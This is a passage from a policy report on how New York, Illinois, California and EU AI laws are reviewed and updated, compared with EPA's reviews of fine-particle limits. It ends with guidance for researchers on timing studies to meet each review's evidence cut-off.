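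The Act sets no date for the first rule, and as of early December the Department of Financial Services does not appear to have proposed one. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* mentions only department guidance that sets quarterly deadlines for summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models. DIGIT is new, and Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

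Because the RAISE Act has no comment procedure of its own, rules made under it come under New York's State Administrative Procedure Act. That law normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule in the State Register and accept comments for at least 60 days. This is about twice as long as the usual comment period for an EU delegated act, but still too short to complete most new studies.

### New York's yearly report

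From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. The report must also include anything else DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and "recommended updates to this article, if any". It goes to the governor, the party leaders in both houses and senior members of two technology committees. WRFA describes the report as public.

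DIGIT can recommend changes to any part of the Act, including the thresholds and the definition of an incident, whereas California's review covers only three definitions. DIGIT can also recommend no changes, and the Act does not give it criteria comparable to California's five or require it to consult academics or anyone else.

DIGIT should at least have more information than its Californian counterpart. It reviews incidents, recommends changes to the definitions and receives the confidential summaries on internal use, while California splits the first two jobs between separate bodies. If every large developer reports quarterly during 2027, DIGIT will have about four summaries from each before its first report. Outsiders will struggle to check what DIGIT concludes from them, because the summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

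The Act sets no cut-off date for evidence. If DIGIT stopped taking submissions seven months before its report, as California did, the cut-off for a report on 1 January 2028 would be 1 June 2027. The January date is when the reporting duty starts and is not clearly a deadline, so the first report could come later in 2028.

Outsiders can already reach DIGIT in other ways. Any member of the public may report a critical safety incident, though DIGIT does not have to review the report. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The centre may be the easiest route for academics, since its staff can judge technical work and will be in regular contact with DIGIT.

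The legislature could also amend the Act before DIGIT issues any report. In September, Hochul was considering additions such as emergency shut-off mechanisms for models that go out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

### What auditors in Illinois will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the duty begins. For example, if a frontier developer's revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029 and the audit duty starts on 1 April.

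The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the company to publish a safety framework and follow it, review it every year, publish a transparency report with each new model, send summaries of internal risk assessments to the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents and the protection of whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit does not directly cover them. The auditor can still examine how the company identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework must describe this.

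The audit therefore mostly checks whether a company kept its own promises. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test each new model's hacking skills for two weeks before release. If it gave them only four days, the auditor would have to report a material deviation, with the reasons for it. But if the experts had the full two weeks and that was too short to discover what the model could do, the company would still have complied, and the Act would not require the auditor to raise the problem.

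This could encourage companies to make vaguer promises, which are easier to keep. Illinois requires only that a framework describe how the company "approaches" subjects such as risk assessment and the security of model weights. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" them. Companies will probably write a single framework for all the states. If they do, Illinois auditors will have more to check, because the framework will also have to meet New York's stricter requirement.

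Even a narrow compliance audit is valuable, because outsiders currently cannot verify most of what companies claim about their internal procedures. Auditors must have access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and it can restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to read documents on its premises.

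The audit must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, where professional bodies have had decades to agree on what counts as good evidence. The Act doesn't name an equivalent standard for AI or anyone to write one. However, amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others, according to myrewind935's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

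Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The report must assess the company's internal controls, describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, and list any conflicts of interest. The company makes the redactions and must describe and justify them as far as confidentiality allows. The company must also send the state a copy, but that copy is redacted too, so officials may have to ask for more information before they can judge a disputed finding.

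The Act sets no date for finishing an audit. If the first audits take six months, their results will appear in the summer of 2028. Researchers could then compare how different auditors tested the same kind of promise, and check whether companies that deviated from their frameworks later tightened their procedures or weakened the promise. Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk-assessment summaries in machine-readable format, which would make such comparisons quicker.

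### Who can update the Illinois law

The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act, must report by 1 January 2029 and every year after that. As in New York, the report covers incidents and includes recommended updates "if any". The agency has no general power to make rules under the Act, so only the General Assembly can change the compute threshold or prescribe an audit method.

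The Act also has no procedure specifically for reviewing its definitions or audit standard. It lets the emergency agency recommend any change, but does not require it to examine either one. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would have directed the state's technology department to review definitions and standards and recommend updates.

Audit practice can still change without a vote, because the Act refers to best practices without fixing a date or an edition. If professional bodies and experienced auditors agreed that an AI audit must include, for example, repeating a sample of the company's own safety tests, it would be harder to defend an auditor who skipped this. Researchers who develop audit methods should therefore take their evidence to those bodies as well as to the agency. Virginia may offer another opportunity, as DLA Piper (2026)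 reports that a new law there directs officials to evaluate whether a system of independent verification organisations is feasible.

Companies' duties in Illinois could also change through federal law. The agency must designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the Act, and a company may then comply with those instead. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that federal rules must require independent audits to count as equivalent. No other AI law in the country required such audits as of July, according to DLA Piper, so the agency probably has nothing to designate yet. New York's office has a similar power, but only for incident reporting.

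### Updating a law and updating a company's framework

The RAISE Act and SB 315 each require a public body to report on the law every year and allow it to recommend changes. Separately, both laws require each large frontier developer to review its own safety framework every year. California requires the same company review.

| | Report on the law | Review of a company's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | DIGIT in New York, the emergency agency in Illinois | Each large frontier developer |
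| When the duty starts | From 1 January 2028 in New York, by 1 January 2029 in Illinois | 1 January 2027 in New York, 1 January 2028 in Illinois |
| What can change | Any part of the law, including who it covers | The company's own tests, safeguards and procedures |
| Whose agreement a change needs | The legislature and normally the governor | Nobody outside the company |
| How outside evidence enters | Incident reports, direct contact with officials, and in New York the Binghamton centre | Standards, industry practice, contact with the company, and in Illinois the audit |

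A company does not have to change its framework at its yearly review, but it can change it at any time. As in California, it has 30 days to publish and justify a material change. Neither law prohibits a company from weakening a safeguard, as long as the framework still covers the required subjects.

Suppose a university team shows on 1 February 2028 that a common test misses a model's ability to help with biological weapons. A company could add a stricter test to its framework on 1 March and would have to publish the new text by 31 March. It would then be bound by that test, because both states can penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. An official recommendation to put the same test into the Illinois statute might not appear until January 2029, and legislators would still have to pass a bill.

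The laws do not require companies to read outside research, so the evidence has to reach them indirectly. Each company must explain in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, and what criteria trigger an update. This makes it harder for a company to ignore a study that meets its published criteria. If a company commits to revising its framework whenever a new method reveals substantially greater capabilities, an Illinois auditor could ask why it did not do so after the university's result.

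Changing a company's framework is much faster than changing the law, but the change affects only that company and lasts only as long as the company keeps the commitment. It also doesn't help with developers that fall outside the law's definitions. Evidence about dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, or about frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, has to go to the officials who can recommend a wider law.

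### The prospect of federal override

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. That could leave the yearly reports in California, New York and Illinois with few changes to recommend. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors proposed on 19 November to let more protective state laws stand, and that Democrats, who take control of the House in January, will inherit the bill while it is being rewritten.

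## Five-yearly reviews of US air-quality standards

The yearly reports in California, New York and Illinois have no track record yet, but an older review clause in US law has one going back decades. Section 109(d) of the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to "complete a thorough review" of its national air-quality limits, and the science behind them, every five years. The first deadline was 31 December 1980 (U.S. Code, 2011). According to *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), a survey of how US agencies revise their rules, Congress added the clause in 1977 as a last-minute detail while reconciling two versions of a bill.

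The limits cover six common pollutants, of which the most instructive case is fine particles, or PM2.5, which are less than about 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. McCray and colleagues cite a government estimate that Clean Air Act rules produced about three-quarters of the benefits of all US regulation, and another calculation that particle control accounted for 90% of that share.

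### The steps of a review

EPA opens a review with a call for information, a public request for new studies. Its scientists then evaluate the research relevant to the limit, up to a stated cut-off date, in an Integrated Science Assessment. For the review that ended in December 2020, the cut-off was around January 2018. A separate office then uses the findings to set out options, such as a range of possible limits, in a policy assessment.

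The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee examines both documents. EPA's head, the Administrator, appoints its seven members, who must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air-pollution agency. By law, the committee's recommendations are due about a year before the Administrator's deadline. EPA then publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule. The Administrator can depart from the committee's advice but must explain any important difference.

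By law, the limit must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Administrator may not consider the cost of meeting it. The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling on the current fine-particle limit, reaffirmed this in June. Cost matters only later, when states plan how to comply. The Administrator can therefore use a study of deaths at low pollution levels to set the limit, but not a study of compliance costs.

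### A research programme for the next review

EPA set its first fine-particle limits in July 1997, including an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). The scientific evidence was uncertain, and the limits would be expensive to meet. Congress expected another review in 2003 and paid for research to reduce the uncertainty before then. It also told EPA to have the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, monitor progress and advise on what to study. The Council's committee first met in 1998 and published four reports, the last being *Research Priorities for Airborne Particulate Matter* (2004).

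The committee derived ten research topics from the uncertainties that mattered for the limit. They included how well outdoor monitors reflect the air people breathe, which particles do the most damage, who is most susceptible, how particles injure the body, and how much the results depend on the statistical method. The committee scheduled the topics in sequence over 13 years and estimated their cost. It judged each by its scientific value, its value for the decision, and whether the work was feasible in time.

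EPA budgeted $321 million for this research from 1998 to 2003, or $368 million including related technical work. Congress separately required the federal government to pay the full cost of a national network of fine-particle monitors, according to the U.S. Code. The network showed which places exceeded the limit and gave researchers exposure data.

Studies in which people carried personal monitors found that outdoor pollution was a key reason exposure varied, which supported using outdoor measurements in health research. But a National Research Council committee found only modest progress in identifying which components of the particle mixture are most toxic, partly because scientists had followed their own interests and left much of the question unexplored. The limit still treats every microgram of fine particles as equally harmful, which the committee said "greatly oversimplifies" the biology.

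The research also found that a widely used statistical package had caused errors in studies comparing daily pollution with daily deaths and hospital admissions. When researchers reanalysed several important studies, the estimated effects were somewhat lower. The reanalysis delayed EPA's review, but without it EPA could have based a limit on estimates that were too high.

Both the research and the review ran late. The committee's final report came out in 2004, before EPA had finished its own summary of the science, so the committee could not tell whether the new studies had influenced the recommendations. EPA completed the review in September 2006, and the Congressional Research Service (2007) describes the advisory committee as "sharply critical" of several of its decisions. The Administrator kept the annual limit at 15 µg/m³, although most of the advisers wanted it lower. The D.C. Circuit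 sent that decision back to EPA in 2009, and EPA lowered the limit to 12 µg/m³ in December 2012. Research planned for a 2003 review therefore contributed to a lower annual limit about nine years later than expected.

### Cohort studies of people below the limit

With the limit at 12, the next reviewers would have to judge whether pollution below that level still killed people. The Health Effects Institute, a research body funded jointly by EPA and the motor-vehicle industry, commissioned three teams to study the question in the United States, Canada and Europe. Each team used a cohort design, which follows a large group of people over time and compares death rates between those with more and less exposure.

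Francesca Dominici's team at Harvard studied death rates using records from Medicare, the public health insurance programme that covers nearly all older Americans. The team estimated pollution in each postal area from monitor readings, satellite data and computer models, so it could include people who lived far from any monitor. Early results in 2017 covered about 61 million people. Each additional 10 µg/m³ of fine particles was associated with a 7.3% higher death rate, or 13.6% higher when the team counted only years in which exposure was below 12 µg/m³. A 2020 analysis of 68.5 million people used methods designed to separate cause from correlation and estimated that reducing fine particles by 10 µg/m³ would reduce the risk of death by 6 to 7%.

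The Canadian team linked 7.1 million census respondents to death records and found that the risk of death was about 8% higher for each additional 10 µg/m³. In Europe, national records for 28 million people showed a risk about 5% higher for each additional 5 µg/m³. Among about 325,000 Europeans for whom researchers had details such as smoking habits, the risk was 13% higher for the same increase.

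The estimates differ a lot in size but agree in direction, in countries with different health systems and sources of pollution. None comes from an experiment, and Medicare records do not show who smokes, so the American figures would be too high if smokers tended to live in more polluted places. Smoking is less likely to explain the whole association, because the association remained in the European data after researchers adjusted for smoking.

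### Twelve in 2020, nine in 2024

EPA had the early Medicare results when it decided in December 2020 to keep the limit at 12 µg/m³. Some members of its advisory committee thought the evidence linking fine particles to death was still too uncertain, while others pointed to studies that, like the Medicare study, found an association even after excluding people exposed to levels above the limit.

The Administrator sided with the first group, and his method of weighing the studies made the decision much easier to defend. He took the average pollution level in each US study that had relied on monitors, then averaged those figures to get 13.5 µg/m³, which was above the existing limit. This calculation excluded the Medicare analyses because they estimated exposure with models.

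In June 2021, under President Biden, EPA announced that it would reconsider the limit. Its scientists wrote a supplement to the earlier assessment, covering studies published up to March 2021, and in March 2024 the new Administrator lowered the limit to 9. According to the D.C. Circuit, he gave weight to studies that used modelled exposure, a method he considered an advance, and set the limit slightly below the lowest average pollution level in any key US study.

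| | December 2020 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence cut-off | Around January 2018 | March 2021 |
| Advisory committee | Divided | Unanimous that 12 was too high; most members wanted 8 to 10, the rest 10 to 11 |
| Reference level from the studies | Average of study averages, 13.5 µg/m³ | Lowest study average, 9.3 µg/m³ |
| Annual limit | Kept at 12 µg/m³ | Lowered to 9 µg/m³ |

Regulators can reach opposite decisions from the same evidence, depending on whether they judge a limit against the average pollution level across studies or the lowest. Suppose five studies find harm at average levels of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 µg/m³. The average across the studies is 14, which seems to support a limit of 12, but the lowest level is 10, which suggests that 12 is too high. If a sixth study finds harm at an average of 9, the average across studies falls only to 13.2, but the lowest level falls to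 9, so a single new study can determine the limit when regulators use the lowest level.

The evidence changed between the two decisions. Newer studies controlled better for other causes of death, and some tracked health after pollution fell. One advisory committee member who served in both reviews first supported a limit of 12 and later called it inadequate, which is fairly good evidence that the new studies mattered. But most of the other members were new appointees of a different Administrator, so the committee's move from division to unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks.

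Even the unanimous committee did not agree on a specific limit. Industry groups argued that EPA's own reasoning pointed to a limit of 10 µg/m³. EPA had calculated that a limit 15 to 18% above the study averages, or 10.7 to 11 µg/m³, would generally keep exposure below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. The Administrator chose a lower limit to also protect people in the most polluted parts of each area. The court accepted this as a legitimate judgment and added that the same evidence might have supported other choices.

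### The 2024 limit after the court ruling

The limit of 9 µg/m³ remains in force, although EPA no longer supports it. In November 2025, under President Trump, the agency asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down its own rule. It argued that it had exceeded its authority by acting outside the five-year cycle without a thorough review, and that it should have considered costs. All three judges rejected these arguments on 26 June 2026. They held that EPA must carry out a thorough review every five years but may revise a limit sooner without one, because reviewing studies unlikely to affect the result would delay a response to new science.

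On 28 August, business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). As of mid-November, the Court does not appear to have decided whether to hear it.

The ruling makes the system faster for officials of either party. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) emphasises EPA's ability to respond when new science emerges. A lawyer at the law firm Bracewell points out that the present EPA could use the same shortcut to reconsider the 2024 limit (Bracewell, 2026). EPA would still need scientific reasons that a court would accept. The arguments in its 2025 request, which concerned its authority and costs, would not be enough to justify a new limit.

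The limit has had less practical effect than its legal status suggests. Areas that fail to meet it have to plan reductions only after EPA designates them, and EPA missed its 7 February 2026 deadline for doing so (Nashashibi, *EPA Holds Off on PM2.5 Designations as Court Decision Remains Pending*, 2026). Health and environmental groups sued on 13 April (Jenner & Block, *NAAQS*, 2026). A federal court in California has since ordered EPA to finish the designations by 6 February 2027 (Jones, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, 2026).

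### Five years on paper

EPA has rarely kept to the five-year cycle. The table shows its decisions on the annual fine-particle limit.

| Decision | Time since the previous one | Annual limit |
|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | First limit | 15 µg/m³ |
| September 2006 | 9 years 2 months | 15 µg/m³ |
| December 2012 | 6 years 3 months | 12 µg/m³ |
| December 2020 | 8 years | 12 µg/m³ |
| March 2024 (outside the cycle) | 3 years 3 months | 9 µg/m³ |

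The three scheduled reviews after 1997 took almost eight years on average. McCray and colleagues found that EPA had begun several of its air-quality reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. Courts enforced deadlines for the fine-particle decisions of 1997 and 2012. Without the right to sue, the gaps between reviews would probably have been longer.

The reviews changed policy despite the delays. By 2010, EPA had completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others. The reviews also changed what EPA measured. Early rules counted all airborne particles, including visible soot. After studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, EPA switched to measuring particles under 10 micrometres and then added a separate limit for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues doubt that this would have happened as readily without compulsory reviews. They also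 suggest that an interval longer than five years might be adequate, given the pace of the science.

The revision outside the five-year cycle was faster, but it still took 33 months, from the announcement in June 2021 to the final rule in March 2024. It took that long even though EPA updated only part of its scientific assessment. In both of the most recent decisions, the newest evidence in the science assessment was about three years old when EPA issued the final rule.

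### How rarely US regulators plan to revise their rules

McCray and colleagues asked how often US agencies apply new knowledge to existing rules. They use the term "planned adaptation" for programmes in which the government commits in advance to re-examine a policy from scratch and systematically gathers new evidence to inform the review.

McCray and colleagues compiled a list of 32 federal initiatives from a report by two government lawyers, the history of regulatory reform and conversations with officials. More than half failed a basic check of whether the initiative had taken place and had involved substantive changes to rules. Six of these were agency promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of the reviews had happened. Other programmes changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered it but left the rules as they were.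 The highway safety agency, for instance, published evaluations of its past rules, but its staff did not know of any case in which it had used one to adjust a rule.

Only five of the 32 programmes met both conditions. They covered air-quality limits, aircraft safety, medicines, and nutrition standards for humans and for animals. The share of all US rules that are adaptive is probably much lower than 5 in 32, because the list included only programmes that someone had already identified as reviewing rules.

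The aircraft programme has no fixed cycle. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident and sends recommendations to regulators, who had implemented more than 80% of them. The board became independent of the transport department in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice.

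All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. Where adaptation exists, the push for it has usually come from outside the agency. McCray and colleagues suggest that agencies avoid adaptation because a rule that may soon change is harder to enforce, reversing a decision looks weak, and there is little money for reopening old questions. Companies may also prefer a bad rule to an unstable one. But treating a rule as permanent discourages research, since nobody has much reason to fund work on a question the government considers closed.

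Interest in the idea has since spread to newer technologies. The International Risk Governance Council held a conference on it in January 2016, with sessions on autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine, according to its *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018).

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Most AI review clauses meet only half of McCray and colleagues' definition of planned adaptation. The EU's AI Act and the state laws commit public bodies to reviews or reports, but the review clauses provide no money for research. For their first reviews, the European Commission and California's Department of Technology mostly gathered existing material, such as press reports and public comments. The Joint Research Centre's studies of the EU compute threshold are closer to the fine-particle programme, but on a far smaller scale.

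The EU's procedure for that threshold also lacks a duty to explain like EPA's. An Administrator who rejects the advisory committee's range must give reasons that a court can examine, whereas the Commission can leave the threshold unchanged without publishing a reply to the outside experts who advised raising it. EPA's duty left a record of how each Administrator weighed the studies, though it did not prevent the reversals in Washington.

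Training compute also resembles particle mass in that both are convenient proxies for harm. Regulators know that particle mass ignores toxicity, but they have used it for decades because monitors can measure it everywhere. This is some reassurance to defenders of compute thresholds. However, the change from visible soot to fine particles suggests that a good review must be able to change what is measured as well as the threshold.

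The comparison is weakest on speed, because AI changes much faster than air pollution. The mixture of particles in the air varies, but 9 µg/m³ will mean much the same exposure in 2036 as it does now, so a study of people who lived through the early 2000s is still relevant. At the growth rates Erben and colleagues report, the largest AI training runs would grow at least 64-fold in the three years that EPA took from evidence cut-off to final rule. A five-yearly cycle would be too slow to keep a compute threshold current, although it might suit questions whose answers change more slowly, such as whether a regulator has enough staff.

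Air-pollution researchers can also count deaths in official records and compare tens of millions of people exposed to different levels of pollution, which lets them detect small effects. The worst harms that AI laws address are rare or have not happened, and near misses do not appear in death records. Comparison groups are also harder to find because a company can release a model in most of the world on the same day. Cohort studies may be more realistic for common harms, such as those from companion chatbots, if companies share data on who uses the chatbots and how much.

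EPA also has permanent scientific staff who carry knowledge from one review to the next, and an advisory committee that has existed since 1977. The AI Act's scientific panel could become something similar, but it is only about six months old. SB 53 does not give California's Department of Technology a scientific committee to examine the evidence before each yearly report.

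## Planning a study to fit a review cycle

A researcher planning a study around one of these procedures needs to know who decides, what the legal test is and when officials stop accepting evidence.

| Procedure | Who decides | Legal test | Evidence accepted | Evidence cut-off | Interval | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Threshold must reflect the state of the art | Any, including comments on the draft | End of the comment period, usually four weeks | None | Yes |
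| EU decision on a single model | Commission | Capabilities or impact equivalent to the most advanced models | Seven criteria, alerts from the scientific panel | None | None | Yes, for that model |
| EU bans and high-risk list | Commission assesses both and can change the list; Parliament and Council vote on bans | Bans: serious harm and a gap in EU law. List: risk at least equal to a listed use | Governments' views, consultation, incident reports | Known for the first review: 31 May 2025 (incidents), 18 July 2025 (submissions) | Yearly | No |
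| EU evaluation due August 2028 | Commission reports; Parliament and Council vote on amendments | Whether amendments are needed | Findings of EU bodies and other relevant sources | Estimated: October to December 2027 | Mostly four years | No |
| EU Code of Practice and guidelines | AI Office and signatories; Commission | Change when technology, risks or experience require it | Expert advice, consultations | Not announced | Code: two years at most. Guidelines: none | Not formally |
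| California's definitions | Department of Technology advises; Legislature decides | Definitions must match the frontier, under five criteria | Online form, other recent evidence | Known for the first report: 1 June 2026 | Yearly | No |
| New York's report | DIGIT advises; legislature decides | None | Incident reports, company summaries, anything DIGIT finds relevant | None set | Yearly from 2028 | No, though DIGIT can make some rules |
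| Illinois's report | Emergency agency advises; General Assembly decides | None | Incident reports, other information | None set | Yearly from 2029 | No |
| US air-quality limits | EPA Administrator | Protect health with an adequate margin of safety, whatever the cost | Published studies | About three years before the last two decisions | Five years in law, about eight in practice | Yes |

Reviews of AI laws that have a fixed date end in advice or a report, while the EU decisions that bind companies have no set date. A researcher who times a study for one of these reviews will therefore usually need someone to take a further decision afterwards. Researchers can send evidence for a binding decision at any time, but they may wait years for an answer.

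The tests also differ in how much they help researchers design a study. California's criteria and the EU's comparison with listed uses are specific enough to determine what to measure. In New York and Illinois, researchers have to explain for themselves why a result should change the law.

### From the legal test to a registered plan

Suppose a team wants to study AI systems that set prices for motor insurance. The high-risk list covers life and health insurance, and the European Commission reports that several respondents to the first yearly review asked why it covers only those two. The Commission can add a use only if it finds that the use poses at least as much risk as one already listed.

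Before designing the study, the team should write down the finding that would meet this test. That finding might be that AI systems wrongly refuse or overcharge applicants for motor insurance at least as often as applicants for health insurance, with consequences at least as serious. A 6% error rate in motor insurance would mean little without a health insurance rate to compare it with. If the health insurance rate were 5%, the comparison would answer part of the legal question, but the team would still have to compare how much money people lost and how long they went without cover.

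The next step is to count back from the evidence cut-off rather than the report's due date. If the cut-off is 1 June, as it was in California this year, a six-month study has to begin by 1 December of the previous year. Counting back from a due date of 1 January would have the team start on 1 July, a month after submissions closed.

The best channel depends on who will use the evidence. A public consultation is open to everyone, but officials may have hundreds of responses to read. A panel member or a contractor working on a supporting study may have more time to examine the team's method. For motor insurance, the team could also approach national officials who sit on the European AI Board's subgroup on AI in financial services, which the Commission consulted in 2025.

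Finally, the team should register its plan by publishing a dated version before it collects any data. The plan should state what result would count against the change. For example, the team could commit to reporting that the case for listing motor insurance is weak if the error rate there is less than half the rate in health insurance. This gives officials a reason to trust a positive result. A negative result is still useful. In its first review the Commission treated a lack of incidents as a sign of low risk, and a careful study that looked for harm and found little would be much better evidence.

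### Two schedules from December 2026

California lists the second report on the definitions of a frontier developer as due on 1 January 2028. The schedule below assumes that the Department of Technology will again stop taking submissions on 1 June.

| Date | Step | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2026 | Draft the finding and the contrary result | Team's target |
| 1 January 2027 | Department's first report due; check it for open questions | Set by law |
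| 15 January 2027 | Register the plan | Team's target |
| 15 January to 31 March 2027 | Collect data | Team's target |
| April 2027 | Analyse the data; another group repeats the main calculation | Team's target |
| 10 May 2027 | Publish the paper and data | Team's target |
| 17 May 2027 | Submit through the online form | Team's target |
| 1 June 2027 | Input window closes | **Assumed**, from 2026 |
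| 1 October 2027 | Send officials an updated measurement | Team's target |
| 1 January 2028 | Second report due | Set by law |
| 1 January 2029 | Earliest new definition | **Assumed**, if a bill follows SB 53's calendar |

This leaves about eleven weeks to collect data, which is enough for a study that uses public information or existing models but not for one that follows people over time. The California Department of Technology could also choose an earlier date. It says it runs a mailing list for the review, and joining that list is the simplest precaution. A team could also prepare interim results by the end of February.

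The cut-off for the EU evaluation due on 2 August 2028 has to be estimated from precedents. The consultation for the first yearly review of the AI Act closed 306 days before the report. The same gap would put the cut-off at 1 October 2027, while the gap for the second GDPR report would put it at about 10 November 2027.

A later estimate comes from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. The European Commission's *Consultation on the first review of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) closed on 24 September 2025, 221 days before the review was due on 3 May 2026. Counting back 221 days from August 2028 gives 25 December 2027. Planning for the earliest of these dates is safer.

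| Date | Step | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | Register the plan | Team's target |
| February 2027 | Contractor begins a supporting study; send it the plan | **Assumed**, if the Commission orders one |
| March to June 2027 | First round of measurements | Team's target |
| 9 July 2027 | Twelve-week public questionnaire opens | **Assumed**, from the October cut-off |
| 1 September 2027 | Publish and submit the first results | Team's target |
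| 1 October 2027 | Earliest likely cut-off | **Assumed**, from the yearly review |
| 15 November 2027 | Publish the second round | Team's target |
| 25 December 2027 | Latest likely cut-off | **Assumed**, from the Digital Markets Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Report due | Set by law |
| April 2029 | Earliest amendment in force | **Assumed**, from the speed of the 2026 regulation |

Any outside contractor working on a review deserves researchers' early attention. European Commission officials drew on a contractor's study when they decided, in the *DMA Review*, not to extend the messaging rules to social networks. The public consultation received more than 450 contributions, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, so a single submission could easily have gone unnoticed.

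### A small study now or a larger one later

A team often has to choose between a quick study that meets the next cut-off and a better one that misses it. A rough estimate of a study's value is:

Expected value = chance of being ready × chance that officials consider it × chance that it changes the decision × benefit of the change

Each chance is conditional on the previous step succeeding. The numbers below are invented. In this example, a better rule would bring 10 units of benefit a year until technology overtook it, eight years after the current window.

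| | Small study, this window | Larger study, next yearly window | Larger study, next four-yearly window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being ready | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of being considered | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of changing the decision | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Years of benefit left | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Benefit if the rule changes | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Expected value | 3.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

With yearly reviews, the larger study is the better choice, because missing a window loses only one year of benefit. With reviews every four years, missing a window loses four years of benefit, half the useful life of the rule, and the small study is better. The larger study would then need about an 18% chance of changing the decision to match the small study's expected benefit.

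The estimate leaves out costs. If the larger study cost three times as much, the small one would give more value for money in both cases, provided the team had another good use for the savings. The delay from missing the 2028 evaluation may also be shorter than four years. The next scheduled evaluation of new areas for the high-risk list is in 2032, but the general evaluation of 2029 covers the whole Act, and the Commission can propose an amendment at any time.

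A 50% chance of being considered is probably too high. *Towards a Regulatory Cycle?* (van Golen and van Voorst, 2016) covers 225 of the Commission's studies of the likely effects of proposed updates to EU laws, known as impact assessments, between 2003 and 2014. Only 33, or 15%, used an evaluation of how existing legislation had worked. Those were official evaluations, and an outside study may well be considered less often. Using 15% in the table would cut all three values by 70% without changing their order.

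Van Golen and van Voorst also found that an evaluation was used only if it was complete before the impact assessment began. This supports giving a study's chance of being ready in time as much attention as the quality of its result.

### Can outsiders estimate training compute?

California's Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a company. A study of this question could be ready by May 2027 because it needs only public information and a few teams of estimators.

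The organisers would choose about 30 models with disclosed training compute and prepare a file of public information on each, with the compute figure removed. Five teams would then independently estimate the training compute of every model, giving about 150 estimates to compare with the disclosed figures.

The important result is how often outsiders put a model on the wrong side of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose their estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, and are typically off by a factor of two (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). They would place a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP below the threshold about 16% of the time, and one trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP about 2% of the time. With a typical error of a factor of five, these figures would rise to 33% and 19%. The team could register in advance that a typical error above a factor of three counts against the claim that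 outsiders can verify whether a model meets the current definition.

Developers that disclose their compute probably disclose other details too, which would make their models' compute unusually easy to estimate. The organisers could correct for this by hiding the parameter count or the amount of data for half the models. The disclosed figures may also be wrong. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), compute rules rely on companies' own figures, and no independent technical mechanism exists to check them. Models with public training logs would provide a better reference.

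If outsiders performed badly, the Department could recommend mandatory disclosure instead of a different threshold. According to CalMatters, the experts who advised Governor Newsom in November proposed requiring developers to disclose a different quantity, the computing resources they use to automate AI development.

### Are companion chatbots as harmful as a listed use?

Companion chatbots probably fall outside the eight areas of the high-risk list, so a study of them would most naturally target the 2028 evaluation. The Act sets no test for adding an area, but its method for judging risk must build on the existing criteria. The most promising design is therefore to compare companion chatbots with a use already on the list.

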